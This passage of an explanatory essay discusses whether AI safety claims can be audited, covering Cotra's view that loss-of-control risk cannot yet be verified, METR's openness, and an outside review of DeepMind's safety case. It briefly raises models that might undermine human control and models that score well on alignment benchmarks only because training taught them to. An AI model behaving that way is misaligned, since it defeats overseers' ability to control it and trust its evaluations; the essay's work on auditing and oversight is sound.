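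| Words | "Low" | No | Only with a separate statement of confidence | Yes, by being vague |

For the water company, the most useful report would probably give a bound and list the assumptions behind it. A regulator can use the bound to compare the risk with a limit, and an outside expert can check the assumptions for mistakes.

### Is it too early to verify these statements?

Outsiders can check any of these formats only if they can see the evidence. Cotra argued in September 2026 that the science was not yet good enough to verify and audit safety claims about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer control AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on it. The risk is hard to bound with confidence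 even a few months ahead, because AI could suddenly speed up its own development. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for ways to test them, than like auditors checking a list. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy safety methods that work. Researchers at AI companies already read their competitors' system cards for this purpose, but the cards rarely contain enough detail. Publishing would also let scientists who don't profit from faster development help to set standards. METR, where Cotra works, aimed for this openness in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach but left out its prompts and code.

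Companies are releasing models in the meantime, and the review of DeepMind's safety case is good evidence that auditing can already be useful. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, with little help from DeepMind. They had to define "severe harm" themselves because the safety case didn't. They also found examples of people under ordinary oversight causing severe harm without any stealth, which contradicts one of the safety case's central premises. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

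The reviewers found these problems without settled methods or secret evidence, because it is easier to show that a safety claim lacks support than to show that it is true. Cotra's objection is strongest against an auditor who certifies that the risk of losing control is below some figure. It is weaker for the water company, where an auditor can attack the filters and publish the number of attacks that succeed. Auditors can start now with claims like the water company's, provided they are free to report that a developer hasn't supported its conclusion.
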